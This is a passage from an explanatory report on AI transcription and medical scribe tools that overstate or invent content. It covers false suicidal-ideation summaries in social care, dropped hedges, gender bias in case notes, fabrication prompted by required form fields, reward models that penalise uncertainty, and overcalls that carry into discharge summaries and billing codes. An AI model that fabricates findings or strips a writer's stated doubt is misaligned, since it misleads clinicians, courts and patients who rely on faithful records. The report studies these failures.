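Evidence about real records comes mostly from social care, where staff use AI transcription tools that do much the same job as medical scribes. In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, published a study of these tools based on interviews with 39 social workers from 17 local authorities. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* says the 39 included senior staff. Many interviewees were enthusiastic about the time the tools saved. But the Institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*.

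One social worker described in Professional Social Work Magazine a summary that indicated suicidal ideation, the clinical term for thoughts of suicide, when the client had expressed none. Her account implies that she caught the error before it reached the case note. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the Institute, Parker (2026) also describes workers catching false reports of suicidal ideation, and warns of serious consequences if staff don't review the output properly.

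A model can turn a remark such as "I can't go on like this" into a risk label when the speaker may be talking about debt or a noisy flat. An error like this can also begin when nobody has said anything. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE, quoted in Hilborne (2026), *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, points out that some tools use a language model to fill in parts of the recording they can't transcribe. This makes them more likely to produce plausible text when the sound is poor or there are long silences, but also more likely to fabricate. People often fall silent when they talk about something painful, so the gaps may come where an error would do the most harm.

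Unlike the laboratory studies, the interviews show that such errors happen in real cases. They don't show how often, because social workers can describe only the errors they noticed, and those who had a bad experience may remember it better than the many uneventful summaries.

A note of "suicidal ideation" in a file can later be used as evidence in court. Lefley gives the example of a care case, in which a family court decides whether the state may intervene to protect a child. If the local authority relies on a parent's suicidal ideation and the parent denies mentioning it, the original recording would be the best evidence, but some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. Lefley adds that the missing recording could also help a parent whose denial is false. Either way, the court would have to weigh the parent's word against a sentence that a model may have written.

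These tools are likely to spread. On 20 November the British government published its first guidance on AI covering both children's and adult social care. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) cites a pilot in Swindon, where the average time to write up an assessment fell from four hours to an hour and a half. That saving is large enough to explain the enthusiasm, but the announcement includes no figures on accuracy. We would need to compare the content of assessments from before and after the change to judge how the tools affected their quality.

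### When the summary plays a problem down

LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports the best direct test of rewriting in social care. It found that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it generated and summarised case notes. The researchers gave models the same notes with only the person's gender changed, so real differences between men's and women's health can't explain the result. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared more often in the summaries about men.

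Understating a need can do as much damage as inventing a diagnosis. A council that uses a summary to decide how much help to offer may give less to a woman described as "managing well" than to a man described as having a "complex" history, even if both descriptions come from the same case file.

However, the comparison doesn't show which summaries were faithful. Gemma may have understated the women's needs, overstated the men's, or done some of each. "Complex" is an interpretation, and if the original notes only listed four illnesses and a fall, a summary that called the man's history complex added that interpretation. Checking faithfulness would require comparing each summary with its source as well as with its counterpart.

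The LSE result also shows why tests of interpretation can't replace tests of rewriting. Sankar and colleagues found that a person's gender made no difference to how models answered their questions, so they stopped testing every combination of gender and race. The two studies tested different models, so their findings don't conflict. But a council that had relied on the survey questions alone would have had no reason to look for a gender gap in its case summaries. Its social workers would be unlikely to notice one while reading the summaries, because they would see the one about Mrs Smith but never the one the same notes would have produced about Mr Smith.

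## Why do models strengthen what they rewrite?

There are several plausible reasons why a model drops the "might" from the sentence about Tom's lunch when the user only wanted tidier notes, and more than one could apply at once. Researchers have tested some of these reasons on rewriting itself and others only on different tasks, such as answering quiz questions, so part of the evidence is indirect.

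### The conventions of professional writing

Language models learn from many kinds of text, which present conclusions differently. Science news often drops the researchers' caution, and a discharge letter may list diagnoses without qualifiers. A user who asks for a professional register may want only the vocabulary, but the model could also copy these habits.

The best evidence for this comes from Belem and colleagues' news task, which raised distortion in all five models compared with plain paraphrasing of the same sentences. When the researchers read the results, they found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had picked up the phrasing of science journalism. The smallest GPT model mostly kept the original voice and verbs, and its distortion rose much less. The lower rates in radiology also fit this explanation, because radiologists have established ways of expressing degrees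 of doubt, and a model that imitates them should keep more hedges.

The comparison with radiology is weaker than it looks, though, because the prompts differed. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, but the radiology prompt did not. A model that can't reuse "appears to be" has to find a substitute, and few hedges have an exact equivalent. Belem and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the difference. Scientific findings are general claims that resemble text the models have seen before, so the models may readily produce a familiar, firmer phrasing. An X-ray report, by contrast, describes one patient about whom the models have no other information.

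The plain paraphrases are also hard to explain by genre. Academic writing conventionally hedges a lot, yet most of the models strengthened scientific sentences more often than they weakened them, even when the prompt didn't mention a newspaper. And if radiology's conventions strongly influenced the models, they should not have changed "could be" to "are" over five rounds of paraphrasing.

A model's version of a register may also differ from how people write in it. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models on five registers, and none reproduced the range of linguistic features in human writing, even when given up to three human examples. The paper cites earlier work in which a version of Llama without instruction tuning came much closer. So a model that calls Tom "agitated" may be imitating a style that differs from how clinicians write, and it may have learned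 that style late in training.

### Training on what people prefer

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers usually then train it on examples of instructions and good answers, which is called instruction tuning. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to reject hedged answers, or the reward model gives them lower scores, the language model will learn to avoid hedging.

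Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect at each stage of training in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They gave quiz questions to GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models from before and after RLHF, and counted expressions of certainty ("I'm 100% certain") and uncertainty ("I'm not sure, maybe"). The base and instruction-tuned versions used more expressions of uncertainty, while the RLHF versions used more expressions of certainty.

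They then used a publicly available reward model to score answers about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers with expressions of certainty 0.82, and answers with expressions of uncertainty −1.86. In the human choices used to train such reward models, expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of the chosen ones. But expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95 per cent compared with 2.72.

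So these people did not particularly like "I'm certain". They mildly disliked "I'm not sure", and the reward model penalized it heavily. Rewriting is similar, in that deleting a hedge usually leaves a plain statement rather than an emphatic one. Readers still take a plain statement as confident. In the same study, people who saw only the opening of an answer were willing to rely on plain openings nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty.

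Other early work had similar findings. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people preferred more assertive answers, and offered preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence, regardless of quality. It also tested two changes to the reward, and both brought the models' stated confidence closer to their accuracy. This is better evidence that the reward contributes to overconfidence than a comparison of models before and after RLHF, which may differ in other ways.

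Recent reward models still penalise hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one from the 2024 study and the top model in a public ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. A reward model should rank a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, but all five tended to do the opposite. Hedging the correct answer also reduced how often they picked it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 per cent.

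Something similar happens with professional prose. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine learning papers in a confident and a cautious style without changing the science. Six language models then reviewed both versions. Each model scored the confident version higher 1.3 to 7 times as often as it scored the cautious one higher. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered their scores with all three models tested. Removing emphatic words had a smaller effect, which again suggests that the models penalize doubt more than they reward emphasis. However, the cautious versions were extreme, with about nine times as many hedges as the originals, and only two of the six models scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals.

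Developers use language models in place of people to choose between answers for training, and a bias in the judge can pass to the model being trained. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, traced this process from judge to trained model and found a bias toward hedging rather than confidence. They took 96 descriptions of images, changed phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be", and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three judges all scored the altered descriptions higher. In a large set of answer pairs labelled by such judges, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, a small model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before.

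The hedges may have raised the scores because "there appears to be a dog" is harder to call false than "there is a dog". The judges did flag the altered descriptions as hallucinated slightly less often. The researchers added the hedges and the stock openings together, so the first experiment doesn't show how much the hedges alone raised the scores. But the training result shows that learning from preferences can increase hedging as well as reduce it.

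AI reviewers can also reward caution in scientific writing. Liao and colleagues took paragraphs that models had revised to answer a reviewer's likely concerns and deleted only the qualifications that the source didn't support. Two AI reviewers scored the trimmed versions an average of 0.82 points out of 10 lower overall and 1.12 lower for soundness, though trimming also shortened the text, which may account for part of the drop. This may be compatible with the preference for confident papers, since "the results may suggest" makes a claim sound weak, whereas an author who writes "these results do not establish the cause" sounds careful. A model trained to please both kinds of reviewer might delete the first phrase and add the second.

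Automated judges also get qualities other than confidence wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models trained to predict preferences were miscalibrated more than half the time on vagueness and on jargon. If they overvalue jargon, that could help turn Tom's remark about the neighbours into "paranoid ideation" even without a preference for certainty.

None of these experiments tested whether training on preferences changes how a model rewrites someone else's text, which is the larger gap in this explanation. When a model answers a quiz question with "I'm not sure", the hedge reflects the model's own uncertainty and tells the user little about the answer, whereas the doubt in "might not have eaten lunch" is the support worker's and is part of what the worker recorded. People who compared two rewrites with the original beside them might well prefer the one that kept the worker's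 doubt.

### Forms that demand an answer

Some professional writing consists of filling in labelled boxes, such as "Examination" or "Diagnosis". The label implies that there is something to enter, so a model may supply an entry when the source doesn't.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this idea by changing only the format of the answer. In one set of tests, 13 models were shown a social media post with its number of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and had to describe how people had reacted. Each model answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", and in a form that required an answer. The table shows how often they invented a reaction, in per cent.

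| Model | Prose | Form allowing "insufficient evidence" | Form requiring an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 (e4B) | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Seven other open models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

Usman concludes that the form causes the fabrication. That is clearly right for GPT-5.5, whose prose answers almost always stated that it had no replies to go on. It is less clear for most of the others. The seven open models in the last row already invented reactions in most of their prose answers, so the form could add little. Haiku invented less when the form required an answer, because it refused to fill in the form.

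A second set of tests used customer support tickets for calls without transcripts. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it chose one all 20 times. In one case it chose "frustrated" because the ticket was marked high priority and the customer had been in touch three times before. This is the same kind of step as getting from Tom's pacing to "agitated". But when the form had a free-text field for a customer quote, GPT-5.5 wrote that none was available and never made one up.

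That difference matters for medical notes. A drop-down menu of moods or risk levels can't record "possibly" unless its designer adds that option, but a scribe can write "not examined, telephone call" under the heading "Examination". Menus therefore seem more likely to cause overstatement than the headings of a SOAP note. However, two of the scribes in the census described earlier wrote up telephone calls as examinations. A heading may have prompted them to, but we can't tell, because Usman's tests used posts and tickets rather than consultations and the census did not vary the headings.

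The need to fill in a form is a better explanation for invented content than for lost hedges. Belem and colleagues gave their models no forms to fill in, and the models still changed the certainty of the sentences.

### Saving words

Deleting a hedge is an easy way to shorten a sentence, because the rest is usually still grammatical. A model trained or told to be brief might remove hedges just to save words.

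Belem and colleagues checked this in two ways, first with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Shorter rewrites were more likely to be firmer than their sources. But asking for a newspaper sentence still made firmer rewrites more likely after the researchers accounted for length, closeness in meaning and differences between the models.

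In the news task, several models still strengthened about 45 to 55 per cent of the sentences whose rewrites were within one word of the source's length. A model can swap "suggests" for "proves", which makes a claim firmer without shortening it.

A model can also drop a hedge and use the words elsewhere. When Haiku rewrote the finding that peer influence "appears to be" among the factors in antibiotic prescribing, it removed the hedge but made the sentence four words longer. Matching the lengths can't rule out that kind of trade, so the models in the second test may still have been cutting hedges to save words. The test does show that a model can strengthen a claim without shortening the whole sentence.

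Compression may matter more in summaries. The imbalance between strengthened and weakened claims was greatest for academic abstracts, which models were asked either to summarise in a single sentence or to paraphrase at roughly the original length. The published figures combine the two tasks, so they don't show whether the imbalance was greater in the summaries.

### Belief and chance

Perhaps a model strengthens claims that match its training data and tones down claims that contradict it. For example, if its training data often includes the claim that exercise improves sleep, it might change "may improve" to "improves."

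Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim and how strongly, and combined the answers into a single score. They compared this score with how much each model had raised or lowered the claim's certainty. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two rankings are unrelated, was about −0.1. A model's agreement with a claim was therefore almost useless for predicting whether the model would make it firmer. If anything, models tended to strengthen claims slightly less when they agreed with them.

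This isn't a complete refutation, because a model's answers about its beliefs may not capture everything it has learned. Familiarity could still play a part, since a model might use a common phrasing whether or not it believes the claim. But models also strengthen sentences about patients, and a model has no prior belief about a particular patient's heart or whether Tom had lunch.

Chance does not seem to explain the stronger wording. Models usually choose each word partly at random, favoring likelier words, so they could sometimes replace "may be" with "is" by chance. In that case, always choosing the likeliest next word should have reduced the problem. As mentioned earlier, it made distortion of scientific sentences worse, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty. Apparently the firmer wording was often the likeliest option, and random selection sometimes preserved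 a hedge.

### Which explanation has the most support?

Genre has the most direct support as an explanation, because the same models distorted the same sentences by different amounts when asked for different styles. But it mainly explains why some requests make the problem worse, and leaves much of the distortion in plain paraphrases unexplained. Compression has the next most direct support, with a measured association with inflation in rewriting, but it can't account for all of the inflation.

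I would put post-training third on present evidence, though it may turn out to matter most.

Training on judges' preferences would explain why firmer wording is so often a model's first choice, and why models from different companies err in different directions. But the evidence for this explanation comes from other tasks, and the direction of the effect depends on what the judges reward. Forms are a less likely explanation for lost hedges, although they are a stronger candidate for invented moods and findings. There is evidence against both belief and chance as explanations.

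No study has yet isolated the cause of models strengthening claims when they rewrite. Belem and colleagues leave the mechanism open, and Liao and colleagues say they can't tell which part of training makes GPT models so defensive. To separate the main possible causes, researchers could give the same notes to the base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions of one model, varying the register (everyday, clinical or journalistic) separately from the format (free prose, headings or required boxes) and keeping the length fixed.

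Base models are poor at following instructions, so asking them for a rewrite wouldn't be a fair test. Researchers could instead give each version Tom's note and compare the probabilities it assigns to two finished rewrites, "may not have eaten lunch" and "did not eat lunch". If post-training causes the strengthening, the preference for the firmer sentence should grow from one version to the next in every register. If genre causes it, the base model should already show this preference when the surrounding text looks like a news story, and show it less when the text looks like a radiology report. If forms have an effect, it should appear when the text has headings or boxes, whatever the register.

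*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) offers a partial precedent, since it compares the style of base and instruction-tuned models across genres. It also notes that recent base models may have learned from text that chatbots wrote, so they could have picked up the effects of post-training indirectly. This would be easier to check with a fully open model such as Apertus, which *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* recommends for tracing where such habits begin.

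If the preference did grow during post-training, a second experiment could test whether the judges' choices caused it. Researchers would train two copies of the same model on the same pairs of rewrites. For the first copy, the judges would choose the better rewrite without seeing the source. For the second, they would see the source and choose the rewrite that matched its certainty. If only the first copy then turned "might not have eaten lunch" into "did not eat lunch", the judging method would be the cause.

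## Do reviewers correct the change, and what happens if they do not?

When a scribe writes "Peptic ulcer disease" but the doctor only suspected an ulcer, the doctor can put the doubt back before signing. In the largest study of whether clinicians do this, Zhou and colleagues compared scribes' drafts with the final notes at the University of California's outpatient clinics, searching 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections for their 536 hedging terms.

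They concentrated on passages that clinicians had reworded, leaving aside sentences that clinicians deleted or wrote from scratch.

| Hedges in the reworded passages | Sections |
|---|---|
| None in the draft, at least one in the final note | 4,803 |
| At least one in the draft, none in the final note | 3,135 |
| At least one in both | 1,953 |
| None in either | 52,920 |

They also scored how the changes in hedging terms affected each section's apparent certainty. By that score, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 more certain. Doctors may be toning down overconfident drafts from the scribes, but these counts alone don't prove it.

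The number of hedges in the reworded passages rose by 49 per cent, from 6,990 to 10,381, but the passages also got 43 per cent longer, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. The rate therefore rose only slightly, from about 2.9 hedges per 100 words before editing to 3.0 after. In sections with a hedge in at least one version, it fell slightly, from about 5.5 to 5.3. The sentences that clinicians wrote from scratch had about 3.1 hedges per 100 words, so their own prose was roughly as hedged as the draft wording they replaced.

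A rate per 100 words can hide real corrections. If a doctor changes "has viral infection" to "likely has viral infection" and adds two lines about rest and fluids, the new hedge barely affects the rate. The scores for direction can suggest a correction where there was none, because most terms on the list lower certainty, so a doctor who only adds detail will tend to push the score towards uncertainty. The list also contains "or", "if" and "consider", so "Call the clinic if the pain gets worse" counts as hedged, although it expresses no doubt about the diagnosis.

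The individual word swaps are more persuasive. Clinicians' most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly", which they made 71 times, and they changed "likely" to "possible" another 20 times. No swap in the opposite direction was among the ten most common. The scores probably missed these changes, because "likely" and "possibly" both count as lowering certainty. Still, 91 swaps are not many in 62,811 sections.

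Zhou and colleagues compared the drafts with the final notes, not with transcripts of the visits, so we don't know which version was closer to what the doctor had said. A doctor who said "likely" during the visit may have written "possibly" after second thoughts, or for legal protection, which clinicians in earlier interviews gave as one reason for hedging. Another may have deleted "possible" after seeing a test result that afternoon. Clinicians also deleted 216,199 entire sentences from the drafts, and the researchers didn't count the hedges in them, so we don't know whether the final notes were more hedged overall than the drafts.

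I think these results are good evidence that clinicians both raise and lower the certainty of a draft, and weaker evidence that they lower it more often. They don't show how often the draft was wrong.

### Edits that remove the source

In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary that matches lay terms with clinical ones to study vocabulary in 71,173 pairs of draft and final sections from the same university. Clinicians cut lay terms by 28.1 per cent and clinical terms by 29.1 per cent, so they were mostly shortening the drafts. There were only 7,576 cases in which a lay term disappeared from a section while its clinical equivalent appeared, compared with about a million lay terms that clinicians deleted.

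Many of these swaps are ordinary changes of register, such as "high blood pressure" to "hypertension". Some could change the meaning. In 11 sections "vaccine" replaced "flu shot", which loses the type of vaccine unless the rest of the note gives it. In one section "brittle bones" became "osteoporosis". Doctors diagnose osteoporosis from a bone density scan or from certain fractures, so this swap keeps the meaning only if someone had already made the diagnosis.

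Editing also reduced the use of "reports", which Cho and colleagues group with "like", "well" and "some" as conversational filler. They give no count, and some of the deleted words may have been nouns, as in "lab reports". In "patient reports chest pain", however, the word shows that the claim came from the patient, and a doctor who deletes it removes an attribution that the scribe had kept.

Leaving out "reports" often does no harm. Under a heading such as "History of Present Illness", readers will assume that the patient is the source. The omission matters more when someone copies the sentence into another part of the record. A doctor who reads "takes his tablets daily" instead of "reports taking his tablets daily" may not realise that nobody has checked, and might raise the dose of a drug the patient stopped weeks ago.

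Of the 207 clinicians who had used the scribe for more than ten sections, only four left its drafts essentially unchanged. But a doctor can make heavy cuts to a draft without noticing that it turned a suspicion into a diagnosis.

### Errors that get past a reviewer

To measure what clinicians overlook, researchers need drafts with known errors, because a collection of edits only shows what clinicians changed. In one such study, physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages missed an average of two thirds of the drafts with errors, according to a summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Reviewing a scribe's note should be easier, because the doctor was at the appointment. But three patients later, a doctor who reliably remembers which drug they prescribed may not remember whether they said "could be" or "probably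 is".

People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

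A scribe that gets the first nine sentences of a note right may build the same kind of trust before it gets the tenth wrong. The comparison is limited because the radiologists saw a suggested category, not a paragraph of prose. According to the review, fluent, assured language plausibly makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it covered tested this directly.

Reviewers may also notice an overconfident statement and decide that it isn't worth correcting. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 clinical reviewers judged whether errors planted in medical answers could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers assessed each of 117 examples and agreed on 69.2 per cent. Their disagreements were concentrated in four types of error, including overconfidence and additional diagnoses. Without those four types, agreement rose to 84 per cent. Reviewers agreed much more often about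 wrong doses. A busy doctor might similarly correct a wrong dose but leave "is" where the text should say "may be".

Some clinicians notice and object. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 47 per cent of staff who answered a survey had seen a scribe make things up, and 16 per cent had seen bias in its output. The researchers report that the output sometimes leaned towards particular diagnoses and their typical features. One medical officer complained that the scribe had "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". That doctor could correct the note, but the survey didn't measure how many such conclusions other doctors signed without noticing.

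Sometimes the reviewer cannot tell that the note is wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. One scribe repeated 11 of them in the note and another repeated 12. Of the ten errors in interpreting the patient's words, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would have heard the same wrong version that the scribe recorded, so the note would match the doctor's memory.

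### How firm wording affects the next reader

The 2024 quiz experiment mentioned earlier found that people rely on a plain answer about as readily as on an emphatic one. Deleting a hedge could therefore make a reader trust a claim more, even if no word like "definitely" replaces it.

Research on belief supports the same conclusion, with a complication. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people in the United States rated how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading an AI response. The responses varied in how much detail they contained and how confident they sounded.

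Detailed, moderately confident responses changed people's beliefs the most. Very confident ones also moved ratings towards the AI's position but persuaded fewer people to switch sides. When the AI sounded unsure, people were more likely to move away from its position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on.

"Agitated, with paranoid ideation" describes Tom in calm, technical language, without words like "clearly" or "without a doubt." Inflated clinical notes rarely sound like the very confident responses, and this one seems closer to the moderate tone that Wu and colleagues found most persuasive.

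More certain advice from an AI can also make people more confident in their own decisions. The effect was small in an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but readers who feel surer have less reason to go back and check.

Hedges help readers only if they are in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of an AI following someone's instructions to place puzzle pieces. When participants saw only the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78 per cent of the wrong placements and were no better than chance at telling wrong placements from correct ones. When the researchers added a precise description of each piece, and a hedge only where the placement was wrong, participants accepted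 just 36 per cent of the wrong placements but still accepted 74 per cent of the correct ones.

In another version, Poelitz and colleagues placed the hedges according to the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, which predicted its mistakes poorly. Participants still deferred to the hedges, and their decisions did not improve.

This suggests that a rewrite loses information when it turns "might not have eaten lunch" into "did not eat lunch". The support worker was unsure about lunch but not about the pacing, and used "might" only for lunch. If a model added "possibly" throughout the note, the reader still could not tell which sentence the worker had doubted.

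The participants in these experiments knew they were reading an AI's output, and few were likely to be clinicians reading about a patient. Someone who opens a medical record sees a colleague's signature under the note. I expect the signature to make them more trusting, though the experiments didn't test this.

### A possibility that stays in the record

The next reader of a note may also be a language model, for instance one that drafts the discharge summary when a patient leaves hospital. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what such a model does with a diagnostic overcall, which is an unsupported possible diagnosis that someone or something has written into the record, even if it is hedged. (Liu and Nguyen also worked on the study of 4.6 million rephrased notes described earlier.)

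They give an example of how an overcall might start. A patient has asked many times whether a cancer has come back, so the clinician writes that this is unlikely, to put the worry to rest. A model reading the note wrongly concludes that the team is seriously considering a recurrence.

To study what happens next, the researchers took the records of 300 hospital admissions from before language models wrote clinical notes. For each admission, they looked for a diagnosis that did not appear in the record. The model Qwen3.8-27B rephrased one passage from the notes without changing its meaning, to make a control version. It then added the diagnosis to the same passage as possible or not yet excluded. A second model read each version of the full record and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The overcall had propagated if the diagnosis appeared in the summary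 of the altered record but not in that of the control.

Some of the added diagnoses often occur with the patient's main illness ("related"), and others rarely do ("unrelated"). The table shows the percentage of each kind that propagated.

| Model writing the summary | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 31.2 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 4 (26B), the main model tested | 24.6 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 4 (12B) | 10.2 | 6.0 |
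| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 9.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 5.8 | 2.5 |

For the main model, propagation rates for related and unrelated diagnoses did not differ statistically significantly, so an overcall doesn't need to fit the patient's illness to propagate. The two models that propagated the most overcalls also wrote the summaries that an LLM judge rated most accurate. Perhaps more thorough summaries include more of the record, including its errors. Longer overcalls also seemed more likely to propagate. Among overcalls written by a different model, 6.6 per cent of those that added six words or fewer propagated, compared with about 14 per cent of those that added seven to twelve.

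The models almost always kept the hedge. No model presented the added diagnosis as confirmed in more than 0.6 per cent of its summaries. This is much better than in the repeated paraphrases, where "could be" gradually became "are", but here the models summarised the notes only once and were explicitly told to hedge whatever the notes hedged. They were also told not to add diagnoses, and strictly speaking they didn't, since they faithfully reported a possibility that was already in the record.

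One of the researchers, a clinician, then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries against the full records. The clinician judged only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses to be overcalls and considered most of the others reasonable possibilities for that patient. The researchers had searched the records for each diagnosis by its official title and a list of synonyms, so they could have missed one that a doctor had abbreviated. So some of the propagation in the table is probably legitimate summarising.

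Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls had propagated, and the clinician thought five of those seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in the patient's care. Because the researchers chose the 24 pairs so that about half showed propagation, this isn't an estimate of how often overcalls propagate. But these cases show that an unsupported possibility can do harm even when it is still worded as a possibility.

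A hedge shows readers how sure the writer is, but not whether there was any evidence for the claim. If a summary mentions a possible blood clot in the lung, a careful doctor will not ignore it, because possible clots are the ones doctors order scans for. The hedge may even make the error harder to catch, because a confirmed clot with no scan or treatment would look odd, while a possible one looks like normal medical caution.

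Liu and colleagues also found something reassuring about rewriting. When Qwen reworded notes that someone had copied from earlier in the record, with instructions to keep every finding equally certain, the later summaries were about as close to the clinicians' own as before. AI-written summaries placed in the same positions made the later summaries slightly but consistently worse, so the damage came from their content rather than their style. (Those measures of quality hardly registered the overcalls, however, so they may have missed other subtle changes.)

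The experiment used artificial overcalls, and most of them contained the diagnosis's official name, which clinicians seldom write out in full. It also had no human comparison. A tired junior doctor writing a discharge summary from the same notes might have carried forward just as many overcalls.

### How "probable" becomes a diagnosis code

American hospitals and clinics convert diagnoses into standard codes for insurance claims. The code for pneumonia has no version that means "probably pneumonia", so someone has to decide how to code an uncertain diagnosis. The official rules, which differ for outpatients and inpatients, are in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026).

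For an outpatient visit, the coder must not code a diagnosis that the note calls "probable", "suspected" or a "working diagnosis", and codes the symptoms or abnormal test results instead. For an inpatient, the coder codes a diagnosis that is "probable", "possible" or "still to be ruled out" at discharge as if the patient had it. The CDC guidelines justify the inpatient rule by saying that the tests and initial treatment for a suspected condition largely correspond to those for an established one.

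| Wording in the note | Code for an outpatient | Code for an inpatient at discharge |
|---|---|---|
| "Probable peptic ulcer disease" | the symptom, such as upper abdominal pain | peptic ulcer disease |
| "Peptic ulcer disease" | peptic ulcer disease | peptic ulcer disease |

Dropping "probable" therefore changes the code for an outpatient. Vachhani and colleagues defended the ulcer in the man with burning stomach pain as a working diagnosis. If his note had said "working diagnosis" and the visit had taken place in the United States, his insurance claim would have listed stomach pain. With the note as the model wrote it, the claim could list an ulcer.

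The University of California notes were for outpatients too, so edits to them can have the same effect. When a doctor changes "has viral infection" to "likely has viral infection", the code should change from the infection to a symptom such as fever. Clinicians may therefore add or remove a hedge because of the code rather than anything said during the visit, which also makes it harder to read those edits as corrections.

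For an inpatient, a diagnosis recorded as "possible" gets the same code as an established one. An overcall like the ones in the discharge summary experiment could therefore reach the patient's claim as an established disease, even if every model and person had faithfully copied "possible". As safeguards, an additional diagnosis counts only if it affected the patient's care, for example by requiring an evaluation or a test, and a coder can ask the doctor about anything unclear. But a needless test prompted by an unsupported possibility may meet that condition. If the result is still pending when the patient goes home, the words "still to be ruled out" are enough for the diagnosis to be coded.

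RACmonitor's *Don't be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses* explains that the inpatient rule covers the hospital's bill but not the doctor's. After a stay for "probable pneumonia", the hospital can bill for pneumonia, but the doctor who wrote that diagnosis has to bill for symptoms such as cough and fever.

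## Can the usual tests of summary accuracy detect it?

Doctors overlook some of these changes, so a hospital might want software to check every draft before anyone signs it. Several kinds of automatic test check whether a summary matches its source, but they differ greatly in how they score a lost hedge, such as when "The drug may cause headaches" becomes "The drug causes headaches".

### What each test does with a lost "may"

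The simplest tests count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts have in the same order, skipping any words in between. Its score is twice the length of that series, divided by the total number of words in both texts. People normally use it to compare a summary with one that an expert wrote, but the source sentence will do here. If the program counts "cause" and "causes" as the same word, the rewrite shares four words with the source and scores

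2 × 4 ÷ (5 + 4) = 0.89

A faithful rewrite such as "This medicine might give people headaches" shares only "headaches" and scores 2 × 1 ÷ (5 + 6) = 0.18. The inflated version scores almost five times as high because it copied more of the wording.

BERTScore and similar measures compare meanings instead of spellings. They convert words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the words mean similar things, so "medicine" can match "drug". But a claim and its hedged version are also close together. Belem and colleagues measured this with a different embedding model. They had two language models write a firmer version and a more tentative version of each of 400 scientific findings, changing as little as possible. The median similarity between the originals and the edited versions was close to 1, the maximum.

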